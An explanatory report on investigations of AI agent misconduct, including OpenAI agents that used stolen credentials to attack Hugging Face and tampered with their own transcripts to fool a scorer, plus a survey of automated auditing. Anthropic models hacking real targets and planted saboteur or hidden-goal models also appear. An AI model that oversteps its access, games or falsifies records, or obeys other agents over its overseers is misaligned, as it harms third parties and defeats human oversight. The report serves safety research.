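These counts do little to separate the two explanations, because at least 86 of the 100 agents must have expressed both of the top motives. When the AI analysts had to pick one primary motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. Chance could shift each figure by about 10 percentage points, but errors in the labels are a bigger worry. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want other agents' transcripts for what they revealed about the scorer.

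The motives an agent writes down may also differ from those that drive its behavior, as the experiments on the email to investors showed. The false belief has better support than the counts, because the agents acted on it to their own disadvantage. They warned newcomers not to look at the flags for their own tasks. They worked for days on ways to alter the record of their actions, and some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information about the scorer for the others. An agent that wanted only the answers would have had no reason to do any of this.

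### Other readings of the same evidence

The older explanation may still explain why the attack began. The search for Hugging Face credentials started on 9 July, when one agent noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face containing another model's attempts at a similar benchmark. It thought the dataset might be useful, which fits either motive. The 100 agents in the sample joined two days later, so their motives are better evidence of why the attack spread than of why it started.

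The attack may have spread partly because agents copied or obeyed one another. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined in. One reasoned that the attack was outside its task, but added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Only about a quarter of the sampled agents mentioned an assignment from another agent, but an agent can be influenced by others without writing about it. A researcher told the investigators that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions.

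The desire to pass its own task can't explain everything an agent did, either. One agent had promised to run an experiment that would almost certainly make it fail. When it hesitated, another agent pressed it to keep its word. It weighed its remaining budget against fairness and the value of the result to the others, and apparently went ahead. It considered itself poisoned, so it had less to lose than it seems, but it also had nothing to gain. To measure the influence of other agents, researchers could give an agent the same impossible task and technical information, with no requests and no sign that other agents were taking part. If it attacked just as often under those conditions, the pressure to pass would be enough to explain the attack.

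Another possible explanation is that the agents misunderstood what they were allowed to do. In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found strong evidence that agents often knew they were doing something unintended. They found none that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One agent refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, under false pretences or otherwise, calling it social engineering. These objections rarely limited what the agents did, but they show that agents could recognise what was off limits. By the definitions used in model forensics, the attack was therefore misalignment, not a mistake. The agents' false belief about the scorer doesn't change this, because it concerned how OpenAI would mark them, not what OpenAI allowed.

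The investigators also asked whom the agents were trying to deceive. At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and whenever they gave a reason, it was to fool the automated scorer. The agents rarely reasoned about deceiving people, and that reasoning was weak. The clearest cases were harmless-sounding descriptions that agents attached to malicious files they sent to Hugging Face. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

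The explanation doesn't fit well with the fact that the agents showed no sign of trying to alter their chains of thought, which a scorer reading the whole transcript would also have seen. Wijk and colleagues suggest that, because OpenAI tries not to train on chains of thought, the agents may have learned in training that scorers ignore them. The agents may also have got that idea from the ExploitGym paper. Nobody has tested either suggestion.

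### Six days on site

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits, and their conclusions depended on which transcripts they had. OpenAI at first supplied about 285, which its staff had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board, 15 of which concerned the attack. Their transcripts included the writers of only three of these 15. OpenAI later found six, which still left most of the activity unaccounted for.

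For the third visit, OpenAI supplied a broader set of transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators tried to trace another 100 random messages and this time identified the likely writer of 99. One miss in 100 is compatible with about 5% of messages being untraceable, so the result roughly supports their estimate that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the messages. Many transcripts still lacked short stretches of activity.

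Even a complete set of this kind has no control group, because it contains only agents that used the message board. Wijk and colleagues argue that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat, and that this search led them to the board. This is plausible, but testing it would require comparing how often agents with possible and impossible tasks used the board, including the tens of thousands of agents that never used it.

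The transcripts were also not fully reliable. In at least 96 of them, about 7%, agents had tampered with the record, so some of the actions or results it showed were not real. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to spot. They argue that if agents had gone on to hide important actions, there should also have been cases of intermediate size, and they saw none. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on a search that they know missed some cases. A separate log that the agents couldn't reach would be a stronger check.

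The most serious gap was that the investigators had no access to HPIM. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators therefore couldn't change an agent's instructions or resample its reasoning to see what difference that made. A direct test of their main explanation would be to tell an agent that the scorer checks only the flag. If the explanation is right, the agent should submit the flag and stop pursuing Hugging Face. The investigators could query GPT-5.6 Sol, but that model accounted for only about 5% of the agents, and a result for it might not hold for the others.

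### AI agents as analysts

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, and a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words, or 50 hours of reading. The investigators therefore delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents went through every transcript twelve times, looking each time for a different kind of behaviour, such as helping other agents or deceiving people. They rated the passages they found, and further agents examined the most important ones and wrote up conclusions. The analysis used about $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI provided free. It produced well over a thousand pages, and people could check only a small part of the work.

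Some of the AI analysts' errors were ordinary. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. Their tendency to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about was harder to correct. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description, and the AI analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, thought the first might have made the incident sound too worrying, because the other agents on the message board had approved the plan. Wijk told reporters that the AI analysis was "very credulous", according to The Indian Express.

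The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive people needs the most caution, because a credulous analyst will tend to miss deception. Credulity is less of a problem for the explanation based on the scorer, because the order of events and the actions the agents took despite their drawbacks also support it. The 60% to 30% split between primary motives depends entirely on the AI analysts' judgement.

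GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues did not notice it lying in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had. Mother Jones reports that Greenblatt saw no strong reason to expect sabotage from the AI analysts in this case but thinks future investigations probably won't be able to rely on that.

Investigators could estimate how much deception the AI analysts miss by planting known examples in some transcripts and counting how many the analysts find. If the analysts found 60 of 100 planted examples, three real cases in their results would suggest about five in the transcripts. The planted examples would have to be as hard to spot as the real ones, which is difficult to ensure when nobody knows what the analysts have missed. Using models from several companies would also help, since they may be less likely to miss the same cases.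 The investigators needed AI because they could not have read so much material themselves in the time they had.

### An agent's name mistaken for a phase

The word "PHASEONE", which came up often on the message board, referred to two agents, but until their third visit the investigators thought it meant a phase in one of the agents' joint projects. The agent that founded the board had named itself after its task, because the target program in that task had "PhaseOne" in its name. A second agent with the same task and a larger budget took a similar name and continued the founder's work. Most uses of the word referred to the second agent.

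The mistake hid much of the agents' organisation. Somebody who thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project would have seen many agents working on the same stage and missed the second agent, which was directing them. While that agent was active, it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that came from it, directly or through others.

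Messages with the same signature should come from many agents if the signature names a phase, but nearly all from one transcript if it names an agent. The investigators could check this only once they had enough transcripts to trace almost any message to its writer. According to The Indian Express, Cotra said that they learned about the agents' complex organisation only on their last day at OpenAI. OpenAI had originally invited them for two days. An account written after two days would probably have described the agents' cooperation without its main coordinator.

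### Scope and independence

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigators could not examine whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, or how training produced the behaviour. The scope also excluded the agents' later break-in at OpenAI itself. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, told reporters that the investigation covered "arguably not even the most important parts" of the incident, according to The Indian Express. He considers the break-in at OpenAI more important for judging how serious the incident was and whether the company is fixing the problem.

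The limits also affect the explanation of the attack itself. OpenAI staff told Wijk and colleagues that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May, so the July transcripts can show what agents did with a board but not how they acquired this tendency.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, down from over 100 in the private version, and commented on structure, emphasis and tone. According to The Indian Express, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objected that outside experts get access to nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect. She sees no reason why AI companies could not allow the same.

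Wijk and colleagues reply that they took no payment and that, except where they note it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some decisions during drafting and editing, but they stand by their substantive claims. Readers can't tell which decisions were affected. Concern for good relations with OpenAI is more likely to have softened the wording than to have changed the counts, but nobody outside can confirm this without the transcripts. The obvious check would be to give them to a second team with no stake in future access.

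### The search for root causes

In July, before its staff began work at OpenAI, METR published a proposal for how to run such investigations. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the most serious ones. METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions.

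Some of METR's questions concern the incident itself, such as which models took part, what safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning developed and whether they deceived people or colluded. Others concern the root cause. Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour? Did it appear suddenly? Would the developer's planned remedies deal with the cause? METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and to need more access than its staff had at OpenAI:

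| Access in METR's proposal | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Running all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts or environments | A bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board from 7 to 13 July |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searching the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| Removing parts of the training data to see what changes | Outside the agreed scope |

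Searching the training data can show how often agents behaved in a similar way before and whether they earned a reward for it. This gives only an association, like the hospital's records of red doors. The last item in the table, an *ablation*, is an intervention on the training itself. Suppose investigators suspect that tasks rewarding teamwork taught the agents to obey one another's messages. They could train one version of the model with those tasks and another without them, then give both versions the same message board. The effect of the tasks would be

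P(joins the attack | trained with the tasks) − P(joins the attack | trained without them).

An ablation would need several models trained with the suspect tasks and several trained without them, because the random seed alone can change what an agent learns. A small difference between the two groups would not prove the tasks harmless, since other training data might teach the same habit. Retraining a large model is expensive, so investigators might have to use smaller models or repeat only the last stage of training, and the results might not apply to the model that caused the incident.

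### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic's explanation of its own incidents also changed on closer inspection. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reported the company's July disclosure, which followed a review of more than 141,000 evaluation runs. The models had been working on hacking exercises and had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic first said that Claude seemed to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation, as it often wrote in its chain of thought.

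After a longer analysis, Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Anthropic had rerun the models with altered evidence, which the investigators at OpenAI could not do. If Claude Mythos 5 had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, signs that the internet was real should have stopped it. Clearer signs made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but they hardly changed its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, when it stopped.

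Anthropic also showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of individual actions without the rest of the transcript. These copies were much more likely to recognise signs that the system was real than the model had been during the incident. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue with its task, and that it was reckless about possible harm. The belief that the system wasn't real may have had some influence, since proof that it was false stopped the attack. But the belief could not have been the whole explanation if the model carried on when there was good reason to doubt it.

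The explanation for Claude Opus 4.7 was different. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because it had the same name as the fictional one in the prompt. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Telling Opus 4.7 exactly which systems it may attack should therefore help, whereas Mythos 5 might find a reason to disregard such a limit.

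Anthropic then looked in training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single cause. Examples occurred in transcripts from reinforcement learning but did not become more frequent during training, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward them. More training aimed at good behaviour reduced the bias on a separate test, but this doesn't identify the cause, because extra training can suppress a bias wherever it came from.

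METR has agreed to investigate these incidents independently, together with a fourth that Anthropic found later. The initial agreement is for eight weeks and can be extended. According to Anthropic, it covers transcripts outside the period of the incidents and lets employees share confidential information, which would remove some limits METR's staff faced at OpenAI. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early October 2026.

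## Human analysts compared with automated interpretability

The investigators at OpenAI left most of the reading to AI analysts, which turned out to be credulous. In automated interpretability, programs do more of the work, such as proposing what a part of a network does, choosing experiments, or naming the goal behind a model's behaviour. Only a few studies have given people and programs the same task, so many claims about which does it better are based on argument rather than direct comparison.

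### From labelling neurons to running experiments

Barez and colleagues describe the early study of trained networks as largely manual. In 2015 and 2016, researchers inspected neurons, the individual units of a network, one at a time. In networks that process text, they found neurons that tracked things such as quotation marks, brackets and line length. The studies of Sokoban and maze agents still relied on manual inspection, but a language model has far too many neurons for people to inspect one by one.

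In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills and colleagues used a language model to label neurons. In this kind of labelling, as Haklay and colleagues describe it, people decide which experiments to run, and the model looks for a pattern in the words that activate a neuron. Suppose a neuron is most active on "ward", "nurse" and "surgeon", and the model labels it "hospitals". This label predicts that the neuron will be active on "stethoscope" but not on "courtroom", which anyone can check by running the network on new text. But the neuron may respond to any place with strict hygiene, including restaurant kitchens. A model that writes its label in one pass can't test that possibility by running the network on a passage about kitchens.

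Rott Shaham and colleagues removed this restriction with an agent that designs its own experiments and uses the results to refine its hypotheses. Haklay and colleagues built a similar agent to study how to check whether its explanations are right.

### One cycle of an interpretability agent

The agent runs on Claude Opus 4.1 and mainly studies *attention heads*, the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. One of its tasks concerns sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the small language model GPT-2 should continue with "Mary". Human researchers had already identified 18 heads that produce this answer. The agent had to say what each one does.

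For each head, it starts with 20 sentences and some results for ten of them. Besides activation patching, which replaces a head's output on one sentence with its output on another, it has two main tools. One shows which earlier words the head draws on. The other, the *logit lens*, shows which words the head's output makes more likely.

The published record of its work on head 9 in layer 9 shows a full cycle. The agent began with the results it had. At the final "to", the head directed most of its attention (81% to 87% in three examples) to the person who wasn't giving anything, and its output strongly favoured that person's name. The agent then wrote five hypotheses:

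- the head finds the recipient after a verb of giving;
- it finds whoever isn't acting, whatever the verb;
- it picks the first person named, unless that person is acting;
- it looks at a fixed place early in the sentence;
- it combines the meaning of "giving" with the grammar of the sentence.

To choose between them, the agent asked for experiments on sentences with other verbs, sentences with the names in a different order and sentences that mention three people. It also asked for a patching experiment and for the logit lens on the new sentences.

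The experiment on the order of names was weaker than the agent seems to have realised, because the recipient came first in both of its sentences. One was "Kenneth and Ryan went to the house. Ryan gave a ring to". A head that finds the recipient and a head that picks the first person who isn't acting would both select Kenneth. The sentences with other verbs put the recipient second, but they also changed the verb, so a failure there would have had two possible causes. Making Kenneth the giver would have put the recipient second without changing the verb.

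The agent averaged 4.5 cycles and 14 tool calls per component. It concluded that one attention head finds the recipient when it is a person but fails when it is a company, and that replacing the head's output lowers the probability of the correct name by 0.08 to 0.16. This conclusion is close to the published label, "name mover", which describes a head that copies the recipient's name to the end of the sentence.

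The agent also wrote that the head encodes sentence structure and not the identity of a name, which fits badly with its own finding that the output points to one particular name. It added that the specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which none of its experiments had tested. The summary gives the right idea of the head, but anyone relying on the details would have to check each one.

### Agreement with published explanations

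Haklay and colleagues compared the agent's explanations with those in six published studies. They used another language model, GPT-5, to decide which published description each of the agent's explanations matched. The agent seemed competitive with the human researchers, although it did not match them consistently. A simpler system that wrote its explanations in one pass, from a fixed set of results, did about as well.

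The published explanations were an unreliable standard for grading programs, because a program could lose marks for an accurate description that disagreed with them. One study had described a head in the model Pythia-160M as a "previous-token head", meaning that it looks at the word just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues ran it on 150 ordinary texts and found that the previous word got the most attention in only 42% of cases. Another study had labelled 40 heads as fetching the correct object in puzzles about which box contains what. Haklay and colleagues tested these heads on 500 examples and found that 28 gave the correct object the most attention less than half the time.

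Comparing only the final answers also ignores the quality of the research behind them. The one-pass system can't test anything, yet it scored about as well as the agent that could. An analyst with a new network would have reason to prefer an explanation that had survived experiments, but this score doesn't show which explanations have.

Memory also inflates the scores. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the Mary-and-John task, it listed the heads by number and described their roles without running any experiments. GPT-5, the judge, also remembered published results. Claude's recall was easy to miss because, during its analysis, it never mentioned recognising the task, mostly used its own wording and still made mistakes. On the box puzzles, Claude did not recognise the study but guessed a mechanism much like the published one. Because few such mechanisms are known,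 a good guess can be mistaken for a discovery.

To find out whether the experiments mattered, Haklay and colleagues mixed each result with a scrambled copy:

(1 − α) × real result + α × scrambled result.

Accuracy fell substantially once α passed 0.7, so the agent wasn't relying on memory alone. It hardly fell at lower values, which could mean that memory filled the gaps, but partial scrambling also leaves much of the evidence usable. If the logit lens gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9, full scrambling assigns the 0.9 to another word in the vocabulary. At α = 0.5, both words get about 0.45, but usually only "Mary" appears in the sentence, which helps identify it as the original word. An unpublished circuit would test the agent's reasoning more cleanly.

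### Scoring a grouping without an answer key

Haklay and colleagues propose a score that doesn't depend on human explanations. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change what the model writes. Each head has one set of weights that determines where it looks (KQ) and another that determines what it copies (OV). The researchers swap each set separately between two heads and measure the change in the model's next-word probabilities, using a standard measure called the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

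dist(h₁, h₂) = ½(√JSD_KQ + √JSD_OV).

An explanation that sorts the heads into groups should put heads that are close together in the same group. The *silhouette score* measures this. For each head, a is its average distance to the rest of its own group and b is its average distance to the nearest other group. The head's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), and the grouping's score is the average over all heads. The best score is 1, and a negative score means that many heads are closer to another group than to their own.

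Because the score applies equally to groupings by people and by programs, it gives a measured comparison of the two on the same heads:

| Task | Random groups | Published human groups | Agent, average | Agent, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's name, GPT-2 | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Recipient's name, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
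| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The human groupings beat the agent's average on all five tasks, though only slightly on two. The agent's best run beat the human grouping on three tasks. An analyst could legitimately choose that run, since finding it doesn't require an answer key, but reporting the score used to choose it makes the agent look better than it is.

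The score measures only how well a program sorts the heads into groups, so a program that sorted them perfectly would get the same score even if it described every group wrongly. Haklay and colleagues call it a proof of concept and don't claim that it solves the other problems.

### Blind audits by people

In a blind audit, researchers give a model a hidden property themselves, so they know the correct answer without having to trust an earlier analysis. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an influential example. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a hidden motivation that, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), produced dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate into every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. To succeed, an auditor had to name the motivation behind them.

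The researchers had trained the model to conceal its motivation, which was a form of reward hacking. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found it. This is the best evidence that people can discover a planted goal rather than only notice its effects on behaviour. A team that reported only the behaviour involving chocolate would have lost, even though its description was correct.

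Three of the four teams succeeded, but with so few teams, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 19% to 99%. In a different game, run by Taylor and colleagues in 2025, some models deliberately did badly on tests, and the auditors could not identify them using black-box access alone.

### Programs in the same game

Anthropic later gave the game of Marks and colleagues to automated agents. The results differ mainly in what the agents could use:

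| Auditor | Found the hidden motivation |
|---|---|
| Human teams | 3 of 4 |
| One agent with chat, data analysis and interpretability tools | 13% |
| Many such agents, with their findings combined | 42% |
| Agent that reads activations as text, without the training data | 12–15% |
| Agent with other interpretability tools, without the training data | under 3% |

The 13% and 42% come from Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025. Single agents tended to stick with an early hypothesis. Running many of them in parallel reduced this problem because they didn't all choose the same one. The 42% is about what four independent attempts, each with a 13% chance of success, would produce if somebody always recognised the right answer among them (1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 0.43).

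Both rates may be too high, because Anthropic had used this same game while developing the agent. The comparison with people is also rough, because the agents and the human teams had the same target and question, but nobody equalized their time, tools and computing power. The human teams appear to have done better than a single agent, but how much better is unclear.

The most useful tools in 2025 were a search through the training data and interpretability tools that led the agent back to that data. Relying on the training data is a serious limitation, because a real problem may come from rare data or from no particular data. The figures in the last two rows, from May 2026, are for agents without access to the training data.

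### Turning activations into sentences

The tool that made the difference is the *natural language autoencoder*, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy gets an activation h (here, the whole list of numbers at one point in the text) and writes a description z. The other copy sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training reduces the average error,

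‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstruction. To report the result, the researchers divide this error by the average squared distance of the activations from their mean and subtract the ratio from 1. Always guessing the mean would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. Both copies first practised on ordinary summaries of text, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and further training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

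This score measures how well a description helps the second copy reconstruct the numbers, not whether the description is true. Practice on summaries and a penalty in training keep the descriptions readable. In one example, the model had to complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description at the end of that line correctly pointed to a rhyme with "rabbit", but it also quoted a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the prompt.

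Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the claim about the rabbit by changing the description to be about a mouse, a house and cheese. They reconstructed activations from the old and new descriptions and added the difference to the model's own activation. When the added difference was large enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The method worked only about half the time, so the description captured at most part of the plan.

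### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Success in finding one hidden motivation is weak evidence of success with others, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models to each have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praising everything that Anthropic's researchers do. They trained half the models on conversations that show the behaviour and half on documents that describe it. They then trained all the models not to confess, using one of two methods. The stricter method penalised confessions as well as rewarding evasive answers.

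The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses. An investigation counted as a success if any of the ten guesses was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Model continues plain text, varied by a helper model | 58.0% |
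| Model writes the user's next message, varied by a helper model | 53.2% |
| Auditor chooses the first words of the answer, varied by a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations by Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Activations pushed towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools are black-box. They were of little use without the helper, largely because the agent used them badly or not at all. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the agent never tried it.

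White-box tools helped in some conditions. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confessing, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. With the stricter training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. The tool that pushed models towards honesty was especially misleading, because the models then often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent investigated those faults.

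Individual cases show more clearly what a white-box tool can add. Some models were sceptical about regulating AI, but only when somebody raised specific legislation. The agent found this behaviour in one such model in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with it, and in 8 of 16 with a *sparse autoencoder*, which splits activations into features that people can often label. The tool showed features for AI governance and for criticism of government, so the agent knew what to ask about. The agent found the behaviour in 14 runs with an *activation oracle*, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, but in 15 with two of the black-box tools.

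In other cases, the agent had the evidence but missed the answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The sparse autoencoder surfaced features about the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis but hard to think of the right hypothesis.

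The study did not test human auditors on these 56 models, so its success rates can't be used to judge whether a person would do better. The rates also compare sets of tools for only one small model, and a more capable agent might need less help to use them. The planted behaviours may be easier to find than faults that arise by accident, because narrow training of this kind leaves clear traces in a network.

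### Programs propose and people check

Many audits now combine human analysts with automated interpretability. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, tested the combined audit that Anthropic uses before releasing a model. They trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or damaging code, and kept two harmless versions for comparison. They made the saboteurs by instructing a model to do harm, recording what it did, and training on the record with the instruction removed.

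An automated agent generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions, and one experienced researcher, Sam Bowman, had two hours to judge which of the five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, giving each saboteur a probability above 97% of being one and each harmless model a probability below 50%. Random guessing with a coin would get all five right one time in 32.

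The agent's summary reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The other two had also committed sabotage in some transcripts, even stating their intentions, and the agent had nearly always flagged those transcripts correctly. But it lost this evidence when it combined results across transcripts. If 20 out of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for bad behaviour and the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.08, which nobody would notice. Bowman found the saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores, including scores for bizarre behaviour.

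This is a measured benefit of adding a person to a program, but it comes from one person and five models. Treutlein and colleagues did not test a person working without the program. They expect the agent would have succeeded alone if the harmless models had behaved as well as Claude models normally do, because the saboteurs would then have stood out. The saboteurs also made no effort to hide. If a model only did slightly worse work than it could, no single transcript would be enough to show sabotage, and a person reading the worst transcripts would find only ordinary mistakes.

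A program's descriptions of model activations also helped researchers explain why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had become fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to search the training data, where they found prompts that somebody had translated into English while leaving the answers in the original language. They could check this faulty data themselves, without relying on the program's descriptions.

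### Cost, coverage, originality and errors

Programs plausibly cost less than human analysts, but nobody has measured the difference. Anthropic says that audits take a lot of researchers' time, that skilled auditors are scarce, and that people can't repeat an auditing game without already knowing the answer. Programs can start afresh each time. *AuditBench* has 56 models, 13 sets of tools and 16 runs of each combination, which makes more than 11,000 investigations, too many for any group of people to carry out. But an agent that succeeds 13% of the time needs about eight attempts for each success, and somebody has to recognise which attempt succeeded. The tools can also require a lot of computation. A natural language autoencoder writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it reads, so describing a transcript of 10,000 tokens would take millions of tokens.

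Programs can read and generate more material than people can, but they don't necessarily cover more kinds of behaviour. With summaries from Petri, the *AuditBench* agent more often recognised models that defer to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, up from 17), but less often recognised models that withhold information to protect animals (37 runs, down from 60). The agent relied on the summaries and explored less for itself. Petri's standard instructions mostly concern dramatic opportunities for sabotage, so it can produce thousands of transcripts without exploring ordinary conversations. These figures compare programs with each other, and none of the studies measured how much a human auditor would have covered.

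None of these studies compared the originality of hypotheses either, and their tests could hardly have done so. People chose every planted behaviour and wrote every published explanation in advance, so an idea that had not occurred to them would count as wrong. There is some reason to doubt that programs produce original hypotheses, because they recall published findings, fix on early ideas and overlook unusual ones. In one *AuditBench* case, summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the agent mistook this for flattery. The same doubt applies to human analysts, who also tend to find the concepts they already have, as the work on chess showed.

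The doubtful head labels show that published human explanations contain mistakes, and the audits show that agents working alone miss most hidden goals. False positives are much less well studied. Every model in *AuditBench* has a hidden behaviour, and the agent gets ten guesses, so the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would report a hidden behaviour in a model that has none. The sabotage study included two benign models, and Bowman had some suspicions about both, but two models are too few to estimate how often an audit would hold back a safe model.

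### Checking what nobody can read in full

A program's answer is easier for a person to check when it is specific. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports an earlier finding that half of an oracle's open-ended answers are too generic to check. An answer like "The model is thinking about instructions" fits almost any transcript. Making the oracle choose from a fixed list gives a clearer result, but someone has to write the list, and an auditor looking for an unknown goal can't be sure the list includes it.

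For that situation, *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* suggests ranking the free-form answers by how confident the oracle is, so that the auditor can check the most promising first. With two of the ranking methods, a randomly chosen correct answer ranked above a randomly chosen wrong one more than 66% of the time on every oracle tested, compared with 50% for a random order. The ranking would save some work, but many wrong answers would still appear near the top.

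An oracle can also answer correctly by reconstructing the nearby text, without using the model's internal state. The study guarded against this with questions about a secret word that never appeared in the text, so reconstruction could only produce a wrong answer. Auditors can take the same precaution with any tool said to read a model's thoughts, by first testing it on questions whose answers they know but the text doesn't contain.

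Some claims can't be checked against a known answer. For example, descriptions of Claude's activations suggested that it suspected a test on 26% of problems in a widely used coding benchmark and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations, but nobody can observe that suspicion directly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested the measure indirectly, and found that rewriting test material to be more realistic lowered it. This supports the measure, although a program that detected only how artificial the text looked would produce the same pattern. To rule out that explanation, an analyst could tell the model, truthfully and in the same realistic text, that it is being tested. If the measure tracks suspicion, it should then rise even though the text looks no more artificial.

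A person can confirm that a model has done something much more easily than that it never does. A single transcript in which a model disables a safety monitor is enough to justify an investigation. A report that found nothing is correct only if the program was right about every transcript it judged harmless. Reading the highest-scoring transcripts, as Bowman did, can't reveal what the program failed to flag, so a person also needs to read a random sample of the low-scoring ones. If 300 of these contain no sabotage, the share of low-scoring transcripts that do is probably below 1%, which could still be about 20 out of 2,100.

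Even a complete and accurate reading of the transcripts covers only what the model did during the audit. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) studied how easy it is to tell Petri's transcripts from real use. The audits had a "realism win rate" of only 4.6%, which rose to 32.8% when the auditing agent had real instructions, tools and code. The models cheated about as often in the more realistic audits, so the artificial setting doesn't seem to have hidden much cheating in this case. But a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could still pass, and reading the transcripts more carefully would not expose it.

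## How explanations enter safety assessments

Before a company releases an agent, its testers usually know how often the agent misbehaved in their tests. The company must then decide about situations nobody has tested. The measured rate applies to those situations only if they resemble the tests in the features that cause the behaviour, and identifying those features requires an explanation.

### What an explanation adds to a failure rate

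Suppose the hospital's robot fails to stop for people behind the glass on 2 of 1,000 trips, both times at a door whose sign had fallen off. If the robot stops for signs, it will fail far more often in the new wing, where the doors have no signs. Going by the failure rate alone, the hospital would expect only about two failures per 1,000 trips there.

The explanation also helps the hospital choose a remedy. New signs would help a robot that responds to signs, but not one with a dirty camera lens. The cause affects how serious the failures are, even at the same rate of 2 in 1,000. Maintenance staff can replace a missing sign, but if the robot had learned to drive on whenever no member of staff was in view, the hospital should withdraw it.

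*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists similar uses for explanations of language models. These explanations can help people judge which safeguards will be enough, whether a model has goals that will lead to more extreme actions, and whether a behaviour will also occur outside the setting where it appeared. The post compares investigators to forensic scientists, who establish facts that other people use to make decisions.

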